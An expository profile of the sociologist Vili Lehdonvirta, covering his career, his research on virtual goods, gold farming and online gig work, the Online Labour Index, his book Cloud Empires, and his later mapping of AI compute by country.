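# Vili Lehdonvirta: from virtual economies to the geography of AI compute

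## Who is Vili Lehdonvirta, and what posts has he held?

Vili Lehdonvirta is a Finnish economic sociologist and Professor of Technology Policy in the Department of Computer Science at Aalto University. Until July 2025 he was also a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford's department for social research on the internet. He has spent about two decades studying how people and companies do business online. He first studied the trade in virtual goods inside games, then paid work found through the internet and the companies that run online marketplaces. He now maps the data centres that online business depends on.

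People who work on AI governance read Lehdonvirta mainly for his research on data centres. Compute governance proposals would regulate AI by controlling the computing capacity it needs, but a government can only do that with machines it can reach. Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Jay Hawkins therefore surveyed where the public clouds keep their AI chips. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), an engineering paper on where to place computing jobs, briefly summarises their finding that a few countries form a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" has almost no capacity.

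*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI models once they are in use, draws on the same divide and on a three-level scheme of compute sovereignty. The levels are the territory where a data centre stands, the nationality of the cloud provider, and the nationality of the company that sold the accelerators (chips suited to AI calculations). The scheme helps show what a safeguard covers. For example, several AI vendors now let a customer confine processing to a chosen region, which fixes the territory but doesn't change the nationality of the provider or the chip vendor.

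Lehdonvirta explained his reason for the work in an Aalto University interview, *The digital world isn’t a separate dimension in some virtual cloud*. One can locate an AI service by the company's place of registration, its headquarters, its staff or its computers. He argued that the computers matter most to a lawmaker: "Whoever has jurisdiction over the computation has the best opportunities to influence AI." He even called the EU's AI Act useless if the technology moves outside the EU's jurisdiction. Read literally, that is too strong, since the Act also binds foreign companies that sell into the EU. It makes more sense as a point about enforcement, though control over computers is only one means of enforcement. Lehdonvirta himself mentioned that Turkey and India insist on tech giants keeping staff in the country so that the authorities have someone to coerce.

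### Four basic notions

Economic sociology is the study of how social relations, status, norms and institutions shape markets and economic behaviour. An economist might explain a price by supply and demand, while an economic sociologist also asks who wrote the rules of the sale and what other people infer about the buyer from owning the item.

In 2018, Lehdonvirta joined the expert group of the EU Observatory on the Online Platform Economy. A digital platform is an online service, such as a marketplace or app store, whose operator sets the rules for how its users deal with each other. The Observatory described platforms as places where buyers and sellers find, trust and trade with one another, and warned that operators may misuse their pivotal position.

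Cloud computing means renting storage and processing in someone else's data centre instead of running your own machines. Most of the growth is in "hyperscale" centres, very large sites that a few companies run in many countries. On CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, Lehdonvirta states that customers get economies of scale, lower capital costs and better energy efficiency, but their countries come to depend on the American and Chinese companies that own most of the centres. According to an estimate in the Oxford Internet Institute's *The political geography of AI infrastructure*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure.

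The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* defines AI compute as the specialised hardware and software needed to train and run AI models. Researchers often rent it from hyperscale cloud providers, which may explain how a sociologist of online markets came to study it.

### From Jippii to Oxford

Lehdonvirta studied information networks at the Helsinki University of Technology, now part of Aalto University, while working as a software developer at Jippii, a Finnish dotcom firm. Jesus College, Oxford, which made him a fellow, describes his job before academia as game programming. His first academic paper, in 2004, was about how EU data protection law affects data traffic across borders, a subject much closer to his present work than to anything he published in the following ten years. He received his engineering degree in 2005.

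He also worked at the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology. In 2009 he received a doctorate in economic sociology from the Turku School of Economics, now part of the University of Turku, with a thesis on why people pay for virtual goods. He then did postdoctoral work at the University of Tokyo and the London School of Economics.

He then applied for professorships at MIT and the University of Helsinki, got neither, and started consulting for digital companies. While negotiating with Rovio, the Finnish maker of *Angry Birds*, about a job as a virtual economy designer, he saw an Oxford Internet Institute advertisement for a post on the digital economy, roughly at assistant professor level. By his own account, he decided to give academia one last try and prepared thoroughly. He told Aalto's interviewer that life is "a series of coincidences" that people can weave into a coherent story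 afterwards.

Lehdonvirta kept some connection with Rovio. An early University of Oxford profile, *Dr Vili Lehdonvirta*, names the company and the World Bank among those he had advised. It lists his fields as virtual goods, virtual currencies and digital labour, so he had already begun to turn towards the study of work.

He started at Oxford on May Day 2013 on a three-year contract. The dated list of posts in Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Vili Lehdonvirta* runs as follows:

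- Research Fellow, and director of the institute's doctoral programme, from May 2013 to May 2016
- Associate Professor and Senior Research Fellow, from May 2016 to October 2020
- Professor of Economic Sociology and Digital Social Research, from October 2020 to July 2025

The 2016 step came when Lehdonvirta's first contract would have run out. He credits a grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, with making the job permanent.

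While at Oxford, he edited the journal *Policy & Internet* (2013 to 2018), held a fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute in London, and spent part of 2020 as a visiting professor at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo. He published two books with MIT Press: *Virtual Economies*, with the economist Edward Castronova, and *Cloud Empires* (2022), about platform companies that have taken over functions of the state. In 2023 and 2024, already a full professor, he studied law at the National University of Singapore. This fits his research, which had come to center on jurisdiction, and his stated interest in Southeast Asia.

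### Aalto, and what remains of Oxford

Lehdonvirta at first held the Aalto professorship alongside a half-time post at Oxford. In 2024 he set up the Digital Economic Security Lab, a joint research group at the two universities that studies countries' dependence on digital infrastructure. His Oxford chair ended in July 2025.

His online profiles disagree about his current post. The Oxford Internet Institute now heads his profile "Former Professor", but the biography below still calls him a professor there. Oxford Department of Sociology's *Vili Lehdonvirta* gives the Aalto chair and an associate membership of the department in its heading, but repeats the old Oxford title in the text. OECD's *Vili Lehdonvirta*, his entry on the organisation's AI policy site, also repeats the old title. All three biographies share whole sentences, which suggests that they come from one text nobody has revised,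 so the dated list is a better guide to his posts.

Lehdonvirta still appears to be an associate member of Oxford's sociology department, which lists the role next to his current Aalto title. It is less clear whether he is still a Senior Research Fellow at Jesus College. The Oxford Internet Institute lists the fellowship, but in the same unrevised biography, and the college's own page predates the September 2022 publication of *Cloud Empires*.

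Aalto University's research portal lists Lehdonvirta as a professor, with research fellow Otto Kässi in his group. Aalto also records that the two released the lab's data repository with two colleagues in March 2026. None of these profiles lists a change of post after July 2025.

### Advice to the European Commission and the OECD

Lehdonvirta sat on two expert groups of the European Commission, the EU's executive, both of which started in 2018.

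Lehdonvirta's longer appointment, which lasted until 2021, was to the expert group of the Observatory on the Online Platform Economy. The European Commission set up the Observatory to track how platforms were developing, so that new rules would be better informed. The group had 15 experts, according to CERRE (2018), a Brussels think tank whose director general chaired it. CERRE's *Alexandre de Streel on expert group to the EU Observatory* (2021) lists their duties as advising on trends, analysing potentially harmful practices and following policy developments. They had no power to make rules. The group ended its first term in February 2021 with five papers and a case study of market power in online display advertising, which the Commission's *Expert Group for the EU Observatory on the Online Platform Economy* (2021) presents as its final report. Lehdonvirta chaired a subgroup and helped get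 the Online Labour Index, a statistical tool from his own research project, into the recommendations on monitoring platforms.

The other body, a high-level expert group on how digital technology was changing Europe's labour markets, worked faster. According to the European Commission's *Final report of the High-Level Expert Group* (2019), the Commission created the group in May 2018 and received its report on 8 April 2019. Its ten members, picked by competition, made nine recommendations, three of which Lehdonvirta (2019) singled out in *A new social contract*.

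The first was social protection that does not depend on the form of employment. Benefit systems tend to assume that people either have a standard job or have none, so those who live on a series of gigs are left without coverage, and companies can save money by hiring contractors instead of employees. The group proposed benefits that belong to the worker and move from job to job, and insurance for people with irregular incomes. Lehdonvirta acknowledged that this might be controversial, because one could try to resist non-standard work instead of accommodating it. He answered that resistance leaves people who are already badly off without proper benefits, and that covering everyone would make the costs of different forms of employment more equal.

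Another recommendation was a "Digital Single Window", through which platforms would report workers' earnings directly to the authorities. Workers would have less paperwork, and the state might collect more tax and social contributions. He cared about having a single window because reporting separately to every member state would further discourage small European start-ups from growing. The third recommendation, on bargaining, was that unions, employers and governments take seriously the informal social media groups where gig workers talk to each other. Gig workers seldom belong to unions, but these groups had already affected some disputes in European cities.

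The effect of this advice is difficult to judge from outside. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Informing EU policy on digital platform work* credits his research with informing the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, which obliges platforms to explain how they rank those who sell through them. It also traces the Digital Single Window to a model he developed with the researcher Daisy Ogembo. In the institute's *Celebrating success*, Lehdonvirta adds the proposed directive on platform work and draft competition guidelines for the solo self-employed. Lehdonvirta and his employer are the sources for these claims, and British universities compete for public money partly on evidence of such influence. The Commission proposed the Platform-to-Business Regulation in April 2018, before either group existed, so any influence he had on the original proposal must have come from his research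 and not from his membership of the groups.

His work for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, is better documented. He consulted for its Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance, in which member governments work on AI policy. In 2023 the working party issued *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, which called for data on how much compute countries have. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, supplied a method in 2025. It identifies the major providers' cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that a provider offers as one location, and counts how many in each country can run AI work. Its five authors are the three who made the earlier count, plus Celine Caira and Lucia Russo. The OECD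 now cites the paper on its public data page, *AI compute*.

### Grants and disclosed funders

His biographies mention three ERC grants. Two of them are large research grants and the third is a supplement.

The first was a Starting Grant, the ERC's scheme for early-career researchers, from the 2014 call. It funded iLABOUR, a project on online labour markets. Lehdonvirta announced the five-year, 1.5-million-euro grant that December in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Major ERC grant for investigating online labour markets, institutions, and movements* (2014). The supplement was a Proof of Concept grant from the 2019 call, which helps existing grant holders turn a result into something others can use. It funded GIGSTATS, a project to make the Online Labour Index a public tool, from September 2020 to February 2022. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, then took over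 the index, according to the final report, CORDIS's *Real-time economic statistics tool for measuring the online gig economy*.

His largest European Research Council (ERC) grant is an Advanced Grant, for established researchers, from the 2023 call. It funds GEOCLOUD, a project on the geopolitics of cloud computing, from 2025 to 2029. Research.fi's *The Geopolitics of Cloud Computing* lists the sum as 2,499,458 euros. About 14% of more than 1,800 applications succeeded in that round. Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Vili Lehdonvirta amongst four outstanding Oxford research leaders awarded major grant* (2024) counts him among Oxford's four winners, but the host institution is in Espoo, Aalto's home city, so the money went to Finland. Lehdonvirta also served on the ERC's panel for Advanced Grants in the social sciences and humanities in 2022–2023 and 2024–2025.

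On his Oxford profile, he discloses his research funders for the past five years, roughly in order of importance. The ERC comes first, followed by the UK's Economic and Social Research Council. He then names the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, which was set up by the owner of the Lidl supermarkets and also helped pay for the Digital Economic Security Lab, and the Hans Böckler Foundation, which belongs to the German trade unions. The rest are public bodies concerned with work and training: the EU's agency for vocational training, the International Labour Organization and the European Commission's employment department. He also discloses his seat on the academic advisory board of Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, and his consulting for the OECD.

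An older version of the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Vili Lehdonvirta* also listed the American game publisher Activision among the funders. The newer list probably omits Activision only because the money is now more than five years old.

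## What did his early research say about virtual goods and virtual economies?

In his doctoral thesis, *Virtual Consumption* (2009), Lehdonvirta asked why people spend real money on things that exist only inside a game or a chat room, such as clothes for their characters, weapons for their fighters and furniture for imaginary rooms. He concluded that people buy virtual goods for the same reasons they buy other goods. The thesis consists of a long introduction and five articles. He had also helped estimate that the trade in virtual goods was worth 2.1 billion dollars a year in 2007.

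### What counts as a virtual good

A virtual good is an item in an online environment that only one user can hold at a time. Unlike a physical good, it doesn't need to be shipped. It also lasts after the sale, so the buyer can resell it, which isn't possible with a service such as a haircut.

Virtual goods also differ from information goods, such as music files, though the difference is less obvious because both are digital. You can give a friend a song and still have it, but if you give away a virtual sword, you no longer have it. Economists call such goods rivalrous. The company running the game could copy the sword for everybody at almost no cost, but chooses not to. In effect, the buyer gets an exclusive right to use some feature of the environment.

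Lehdonvirta took this test and two others from the legal scholar Joshua Fairfield: the item must persist after the user logs off, and it must affect other people or systems. Internet domain names pass all three, so he narrowed the term to things an operator can mass-produce and sell like ordinary consumer products.

He also noticed that scarcity doesn't cleanly separate virtual goods from files, because operators give some virtual items to everyone and some files are very hard to find. He decided the difference was that each copy of a virtual good can have its own history, whereas nobody cares who previously owned a copy of an MP3. In one online hangout, users valued a local celebrity's old trophy at many times the price of an identical new one.

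### Castronova's puzzles

The American economist Edward Castronova had already shown that ordinary economics applies surprisingly well to games. He studied *EverQuest*, an online fantasy game that hundreds of thousands of people played. Its goods took time to obtain, so they were scarce and had prices. Castronova worked out a dollar exchange rate for the game's currency and a rough GDP per head.

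He also found that players' complaints about falling prices fit poorly with standard consumer theory, which assumes that, other things being equal, more of a good is always better. Prices in *EverQuest* fell by 29% in a year, so a player with a steady income could buy more than before, yet players complained. Game operators already knew this problem as "mudflation", after the text-based games called MUDs. It happens when goods pile up faster than new players arrive.

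Castronova responded with a new model in which a game is a puzzle that offers challenge and reward. Each player prefers a certain level of challenge, and growing wealth makes the game too easy. Lehdonvirta objected that nobody had tested the model and that it treated players of a multiplayer game as if each were alone. He suggested instead that items might lose their value as status symbols once everyone has them.

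He didn't test that explanation against Castronova's, and they could both be true, since a sword that anyone can have isn't hard to get or much to boast about. He makes a stronger point when he complains more generally that economists usually take preferences as given. Saying that someone bought a sword because it gave them utility only restates that they bought it.

### Status, identity and usefulness

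He drew on sociologists' studies of clothes, furniture and other material goods to explain the preferences. Sociologists had long argued that possessions signal their owners' identity and social status.

Status is easiest to see in early online role-playing games. A character grew strong only through dozens of hours of repetitive play, so other players could judge someone's dedication by looking at their equipment. Around 1999, players started selling their equipment and characters on eBay. Many other players were horrified and called it cheating, and some operators banned it.

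Lehdonvirta compared the bans to sumptuary laws, such as the Tudor rules on which ranks could wear which clothes. On this view, a ban protects people with plenty of time from people with plenty of money. He admitted that talk of class struggle overstated the matter. Some working parents bought equipment just to keep up with their children.

Virtual goods also help people express an identity, and some are useful, such as a sword that kills monsters. This usefulness is a little odd because the operator invented both the sword and the monsters.

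### The Habbo studies

Much of his evidence came from Habbo Hotel, an online hangout for teenagers run by the Finnish company Sulake. Users decorated their own virtual rooms, and Sulake earned most of its revenue by selling them the furniture.

*Virtual Consumerism* (Lehdonvirta, Wilska and Johnson, 2009) described how users treated these objects. Terhi-Anna Wilska, an economic sociologist at Turku, supervised Lehdonvirta's thesis, and Mikael Johnson was a colleague at the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology. Between 2004 and 2007 they interviewed 12 users, collected material from 24 fan websites and used the service themselves, mostly in its Finnish version.

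Their best example is a virtual record player that couldn't play music. Sulake gave out a limited number in 2002 as part of an advertising campaign. Habbo had opened without a currency that users could pay each other in, so they had settled on a plastic chair. In 2006 users were trading one record player for about 250 chairs, which would have cost roughly 200 euros to buy from Sulake. Then Sulake gave out more record players, and both the price and the prestige fell sharply.

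Other users cared more about identity. One played a doctor and built a hospital ward, using a Swiss flag as a red cross. A gang called the Egyptian Mafia made its recruits wear brown, but members could buy an exemption with one plastic chair.

These examples show what people can do with virtual goods but not how common each use was, and people who run fan sites are probably keener than the average user. A survey in the thesis covers a broader range of users. In July 2008 Sulake showed a survey link to users logging in to the British, Spanish and Japanese versions of Habbo, and received 11,255 responses. Lehdonvirta analysed 5,288 of them, from Britain, Spain, Mexico and Japan. He counted anyone who had bought Habbo currency in the past month as a spender, and used logistic regression to estimate how various traits changed the odds of being one.

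| Odds of being a spender, compared with other users | Japan | UK | Spain | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, compared with female | 1.5 | no clear difference | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Visits daily, compared with weekly or less | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Collects virtual items | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Organises more games and events | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

These are odds ratios, so the differences in probability are smaller than they may sound. A ratio of 1.5 raises a 50% chance to 60%. The most interesting finding is that organisers, who entertained other users, also paid more often, since they needed props and prizes. Collecting also predicts spending well, but as he pointed out, it is so close to spending that it explains little.

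Gender, age and income together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in Britain and 11% in Japan. Activities accounted for somewhat more, at 7% to 16%. The sample was also unusual in that about 56% of the respondents he analysed were spenders, although he believed that only a minority of Habbo's users paid regularly. He argued that any bias would affect spenders and non-spenders alike. That is a big assumption, since non-spenders who fill in a survey may not be typical.

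### What makes an item sell

Another article in the thesis looked at the goods instead of the buyers. Lehdonvirta compared 14 games and online services, drawing on his own use, interviews with developers and two professional traders, and conversations with players. He came up with nine attributes that make people want an item:

- Functional: performance and new abilities
- Emotional: looks and sounds, and the background story
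- Mostly social: provenance, customisability, cultural references, branding and rarity

The categories overlap. For example, *World of Warcraft* players liked a weak weapon upgrade because it made the weapon glow red, which they may have found beautiful or used to show off.

Rarity alone could make a virtual item valuable. In *Ultima Online*, another fantasy game, the developers placed a few lumps of horse dung in the stables when they created the world, and the game never produced any more. Players paid hundreds of dollars for a piece.

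Performance advantages were harder to sell than one might expect. Finnish players disliked it when Sulake sold bigger snowballs in the game *Snow War*. The Korean racing game *Kart Rider* sold faster vehicles, but players had to earn the most powerful items. Because Lehdonvirta chose the cases and sorted the attributes himself, his list is best read as a set of hypotheses, as he presented it.

### Are the buyers being exploited?

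In March 2008 the Finnish newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* reported that a 13-year-old Swedish girl had spent thousands of euros in Habbo. Readers commenting on its website called virtual purchases insane and accused the sellers of abusing children. Lehdonvirta used these comments to set out the popular view that buyers are addicts, dupes or children.

He replied that a virtual sofa is real enough to do much of what people want from a sofa, including impressing visitors. Most hobbies look pointless to outsiders. Gardeners, for example, seldom ask why they should work against how plants naturally grow. He accepted that operators have great power over what users want, but thought this power was limited because users who feel cheated can leave. He added that surveys suggested most players of large online games were adults, and that adults were more likely to buy virtual goods.

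The point about age is a poor defence of Habbo, because its average user was about fifteen and a half and more than 80% of the respondents he analysed were 18 or younger. Adults were more likely to spend in only two of the four countries. Leaving is also harder when your friends and furniture are there, and knowing why people want something doesn't settle whether the seller is exploiting them. He conceded that nobody knew how susceptible users were to operators' marketing. Sulake had already capped weekly spending at roughly the price of a cinema ticket after talks with Finland's consumer ombudsman in 2004.

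Researchers studying spending in games have since given much attention to loot boxes, which players buy without knowing what they contain. Surveys have repeatedly found that people with gambling problems tend to spend more on them. This doesn't prove that loot boxes cause gambling problems, but it makes the worry about compulsive buying harder to dismiss than it seemed in 2009. It also fits Lehdonvirta's findings about rarity, since a rare prize often makes the gamble attractive.

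### Designing an economy

In a 2008 article included in the thesis, Lehdonvirta sorted operators' policies on real-money trade by who was allowed to buy and sell. An operator could ban the trade, tolerate it, try to be the only seller (as Sulake did), or compete with its players. Electronic Arts, which ran *Ultima Online*, sold a moderately skilled character for $29.99. The company could create unlimited characters at no cost, so players could hardly charge more for a similar one.

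Bans worked less well. Sony, which ran *EverQuest*, persuaded eBay and Yahoo to remove listings in 2001, but the traders moved to other sites. In 2005 Sony announced its own marketplace for some servers of the game's sequel.

In his thesis, Lehdonvirta had criticized Castronova's theory of players' motives as ad hoc. Five years later the two published a textbook, *Virtual Economies* (Lehdonvirta and Castronova, 2014), to give game designers the basic tools of economics and to show social scientists and policymakers what virtual economies can do. The book passed academic peer review, though it is largely a practical guide. It relies mostly on elementary microeconomics, with some sociology of consumption, and also touches on Bitcoin and social media likes and followers.

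The book is organised around markets, institutions and money, all of which a game designer can shape directly. The designer decides how many swords exist, who may trade them and on what terms, and how coins are created and destroyed.

Small mistakes in a virtual economy can do the most damage when they affect money. *Ultima Online* began with an ambitious, realistic economy, but bugs and design flaws caused hyperinflation, and the game ended up with a simpler "faucet-drain" system. Faucets create currency, for example when a player kills a monster and finds gold. Drains destroy it, for example when a player pays a computer-controlled shopkeeper. Payments between players neither create nor destroy currency.

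In a hypothetical game, 1,000 players hold a total of a million coins. Each player earns 100 coins a day by killing monsters and pays 60 for repairs, so 100,000 coins enter the game each day and 60,000 leave. The stock of coins grows by 40,000 a day and doubles in 25 days. If the supply of goods and the pace of trade stay the same, the prices players charge each other roughly double too.

The designer could raise the repair bill to 100 coins, but that would take a player's whole daily income. A fee on trades between players may work better, because it rises with prices while the repair bill is fixed in coins. Suppose that players trade goods worth 500,000 coins a day at the original prices. An 8% fee removes 40,000 coins, exactly the surplus. If the designer adds the fee only after prices have doubled, the same trades are worth a million coins a day and the fee removes 80,000. The stock of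 coins then shrinks and prices drift back down, provided that the fee doesn't discourage trading.

In Habbo, the currency drain was also how Sulake made money. When a user bought furniture from Sulake's catalogue, the currency they spent left circulation, and anyone who wanted more had to buy it from Sulake with real money.

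## How did he come to study online labour and the power of platforms?

People who buy virtual gold are often paying for somebody else's working hours. Lehdonvirta's early research was mostly about the buyers. In 2011 he and Mirko Ernkvist, an economic historian at the University of Gothenburg, studied the workers in a report for infoDev, a World Bank agency that promotes technology in developing countries. Over the next decade he moved from game workers to online labour in general, and then to the companies that set its rules.

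### Getting paid to play

In *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy*, Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist (2011) estimated that selling game currency and playing on customers' behalf brought in $3.0 billion in 2009 and gave work to about 100,000 people in countries such as China and Vietnam. "Gold farmers" collected a game's currency for sale. "Powerlevelers" took over a customer's character for hours or weeks to make it stronger. Most game operators banned this trade.

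Most of the money stayed in developing countries. By contrast, developing countries that grew coffee received only 5.5 billion dollars of the 70-billion-dollar coffee market. But the workers' share was small. In a typical 100-dollar order of *World of Warcraft* gold, PayPal kept 2 dollars, a large Chinese retailer 30, a small Chinese gaming studio 45, and the worker who collected the gold 23. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist also surveyed a few studio workers and listed the hourly pay of eleven. Eight earned 10 yuan or less, below Beijing's part-time minimum wage of 11 yuan, although studios often provided food and lodging too.

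Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist estimated revenue for each region by multiplying the number of people who paid to play online games, the share of them who bought from outside sellers, and the average amount those buyers spent in a year. The result for Europe, North America and Japan seems to be a mistake. The stated inputs are 30 million players, 22% and 369 dollars, which give about 2.4 billion dollars, but the published table has 578 million. That matches a calculation using 87.50 dollars, the spending figure for China and other developing countries. With the stated inputs, the world total would be about 4.9 billion dollars instead of 3.0 billion. The estimated number of workers, which they derived from revenue, would also rise, to nearly 170,000. They had already given a wide range of 70,000 to 200,000, depending on the wage assumed.

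Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist didn't recommend that donors support gold farming, because people who get around a game's deliberate scarcity tend to spoil the game for everyone else. They preferred "microwork", which means splitting a large job into tiny tasks that computers couldn't yet do and sending them to people over the internet. The scarcity that microwork addressed was natural, so overcoming it helped the customer without harming anyone.

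In September 2010, for example, an online retailer needed people to label search results to help make its search engine more accurate. CrowdFlower, a San Francisco company, split the job into 1.5 million tasks, which about 6,000 people in 50 countries completed. It paid out $8,797, or about half a cent per task. Average payouts ranged from $0.15 to $1.15 an hour, and middlemen took a cut of that. Some workers were playing online games at the time and received virtual currency instead of money.

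Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist estimated that the whole microwork market was worth less than 100 million dollars in 2010, but thought it could reach several billion within five years. They based the higher figure on the size of related markets, such as traditional outsourcing, so it was more an informed guess than a forecast.

### Counting jobs that cross borders

From 2015 to 2021 Lehdonvirta led the iLabour project. Online labour platforms take workers partly out of reach of national employment law, but they also set their own rules. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* cites a leading platform that introduced a minimum wage of 4 dollars an hour for its users in 180 countries. Lehdonvirta's team set out to learn who makes such rules, whose interests they serve, and how workers respond. One researcher spent a year inside a platform company, and the team interviewed 71 workers and freelancer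 advocates in the United States, Britain and the Philippines.

Nobody had good figures on how much of this work there was. National statistics count you as employed if you have a job, whether or not you also do online work at night. They also stop at the border, while on one large platform 89% of transactions crossed one. Lehdonvirta and Otto Kässi, then a colleague at Oxford, therefore built the Online Labour Index, which started in 2016. As Kässi and Lehdonvirta explained in *Online Labour Index*, it worked like this:

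1. They listed 40 platforms on which hiring, payment and delivery all happen online, which leaves out Uber. From these they picked the five most visited ones that they could collect data from. The five had about 70% of the traffic.
2. Their software regularly downloaded each platform's list of open jobs. A job that hadn't appeared before counted as new.
3. They sorted the jobs into six occupations. About 15% of the jobs came without a usable category, so they classified 1,172 of these by hand and trained a statistical model to sort the rest by the words in the advertisement.
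4. Only two of the platforms showed the employer's country. For the other three, they assumed that each occupation had the same mix of countries.
5. They set the level of May 2016 to 100. A value of 121 therefore means 21% more new jobs than in that month.

They published an index instead of a total because they knew they were missing some jobs, including any posted and filled between two downloads. The index still gives the right trend if the missing share stays constant. But it only counts postings, so it doesn't measure how much work each job involved or how much it paid.

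By January 2018 the index had risen by about 21%. Most of the rise came from one jump in the spring of 2017, which they traced to the platforms' marketing campaigns. Employers in the United States posted about half of the jobs. Roughly a third of the jobs were in software and technology, while professional services such as law and accounting made up only 2%. The mix of occupations was similar in countries with very different economies, which suggested that the customers were mostly IT companies everywhere.

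A newer version of the index added three Spanish-language and three Russian-language platforms. In *Online Labour Index 2020*, Stephany, Kässi and colleagues (2021) reported about 90% more projects in early 2021 than in mid-2016. India's share of the workers had grown from 25% in 2017 to 33%. By guessing gender from first names, they estimated that women made up 41% of workers in the United States and 28% in India. In software and technology, women's share was higher in India, at about a quarter, than in the United States, at about a fifth.

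The new version was a joint effort with the International Labour Organization. After the handover in 2021, the iLabour team expected data collection to continue, and it did for three years. It stopped in September 2024 because of "access limitations", according to the Online Labour Observatory's *Decoding the Online Labour Index (2016–2024)*. The index had always been vulnerable to this, since it could only count what the platforms let outsiders see.

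### Good gigs and bad gigs

Lehdonvirta also wanted to know what the work was like, and studied this with the labour relations researcher Alex Wood, the internet geographer Mark Graham and the cultural sociologist Isis Hjorth. Graham wrote for the Oxford Internet Institute that many people hoped online work would bring income to places where jobs were scarce. The researchers began with records of more than 60,000 transactions from March 2013 on oDesk, the largest platform of its kind at the time, and then went to meet the workers.

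*Good Gig, Bad Gig* (Wood, Graham and colleagues, 2019) draws on face-to-face interviews with 107 people, 71 of whom lived in Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa and 36 in the Philippines, Malaysia or Vietnam. It also uses a survey of 679 workers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Everyone used one of two large platforms, for jobs ranging from data entry to programming.

Earlier research, much of it on call centres, had described computers as a way to supervise office workers closely. These workers had a lot more freedom. In the survey, 74% could choose or change their methods and 72% the order of their tasks. The platforms took screenshots, but workers could easily get around this. One Kenyan worker explained that a screenshot was taken once every ten minutes, so after each one he had nine minutes to do something else. A worker in the Philippines watched YouTube on a second screen. Many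 workers liked the monitoring because the platform guaranteed payment for monitored hours.

Ratings controlled workers much more effectively. Clients rated each finished job, and the platforms ranked workers with good ratings higher in search results. The platforms didn't fire people with bad ratings, but those people got less work. Workers could still do the job however they liked, as long as the client was happy with the result.

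The same system let clients choose among huge numbers of competing workers, so few workers could be selective about hours or deadlines. In the survey, 54% said there wasn't enough work, and the average respondent spent 16 hours a week looking for it. More than half worked at very high speed, and more than half lost sleep, often because their clients were in American, British or Australian time zones. One Kenyan worked 78 hours a week at $3.50 an hour.

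Average income was 165 dollars a week, but pay varied widely. Among people doing low-skilled tasks, a worker at the 90th percentile earned 19 times as much as one at the 10th. Wood and colleagues thought that reputation explained much of the gap, because clients' choices and search rankings meant that work kept going to people who already had good records.

These figures probably make the work look better than it is for a typical newcomer. The interviewees had been active for at least six months, and the survey included only people who had recently completed work, so those who signed up and never won a job aren't in the data. The response rate on one platform was also only 7%.

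In *Digital labour and development* (2017), Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta had already considered what this meant for development policy. They found that online work brought many people real benefits, but that there were far more workers than jobs, so workers had little bargaining power. A training scheme that adds workers could weaken their bargaining power further unless demand for their work also grows.

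### The argument of *Cloud Empires*

Lehdonvirta brought the results of iLabour together in *Cloud Empires*. Despite the title, the book is mainly about marketplaces and apps, such as Amazon, eBay and Uber, and not about the data centres that he went on to map. Its argument goes roughly as follows:

1. **Online markets were meant to do without the state.** The internet was supposed to cut out middlemen and free people from powerful institutions, as Lehdonvirta writes in a passage that an economics blog quotes in its *Book review* (2026).
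2. **Their operators ended up doing the state's work.** Strangers who trade with each other sometimes cheat or disagree. Operators who had wanted to get rid of gatekeepers therefore began to make rules, enforce agreements and settle disputes. They often did this across borders, where many states had struggled.
3. **Users can't vote them out.** A platform's rules apply to its users wherever they live, but the users have no political institutions for holding its owners to account.
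4. **Competition rules alone won't fix this.** A marketplace is more useful when more people trade on it, so breaking one up can destroy some of what people value. Moving to a competitor also gives you a different ruler without giving you a vote.
5. **Users should win constitutional and democratic rights.** Lehdonvirta wants a charter of rights that limits the owners' power, and institutions through which users can take decisions together. His model is the burghers, the townspeople of medieval Europe who gradually won rights from their rulers.

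Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for microwork, is one of the cases in *Cloud Empires*. Amazon built it to have people find duplicate pages in its own shop, then opened it to other companies. Around 2010 it paid workers only into American bank accounts or in gift certificates for its own shops, and later it added payments to India. In effect, Amazon was deciding which countries' workers could earn money and which could earn only vouchers. Penguin's description of the book lists Kristy Milland, who organised Mechanical Turk workers, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, among its protagonists.

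Lehdonvirta nevertheless doesn't expect such workers to lead the change. He puts his hopes in a digital middle class of app developers, online merchants, specialist freelancers, streamers and others who make a good living on platforms. They have money and connections, and they already talk to each other in online forums that could grow into something more formal. His research on gig workers helps explain why, since 44% of those surveyed felt easy to replace, and such people are in a poor position to make demands.

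### What reviewers doubted

The strongest objection to this choice came from James Muldoon, a political scientist at the University of Exeter. Muldoon (2022), in *Book Review*, called the book brilliant but doubted that people who do well under the present system would fight for those who don't. He pointed out that the medieval middle classes did not bring about radical democratic reforms, and mostly used what power they won to protect their own economic interests. The most important democratic reforms came in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and in his view workers were their most determined defenders.

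The book's answer is that the digital middle class is educated and organised, and can act now. That explains why this class could win concessions, but not why it would share them with poorer workers. A merchant might want a fair hearing before Amazon closes their account but not care what Amazon pays for microwork. A freelancer with excellent ratings may even prefer the current ranking system because it keeps newcomers at the bottom. Muldoon's objection therefore seems right about the poorest workers. The analogy works better as an account of how a first set of rights might come about, which others could later try to extend.

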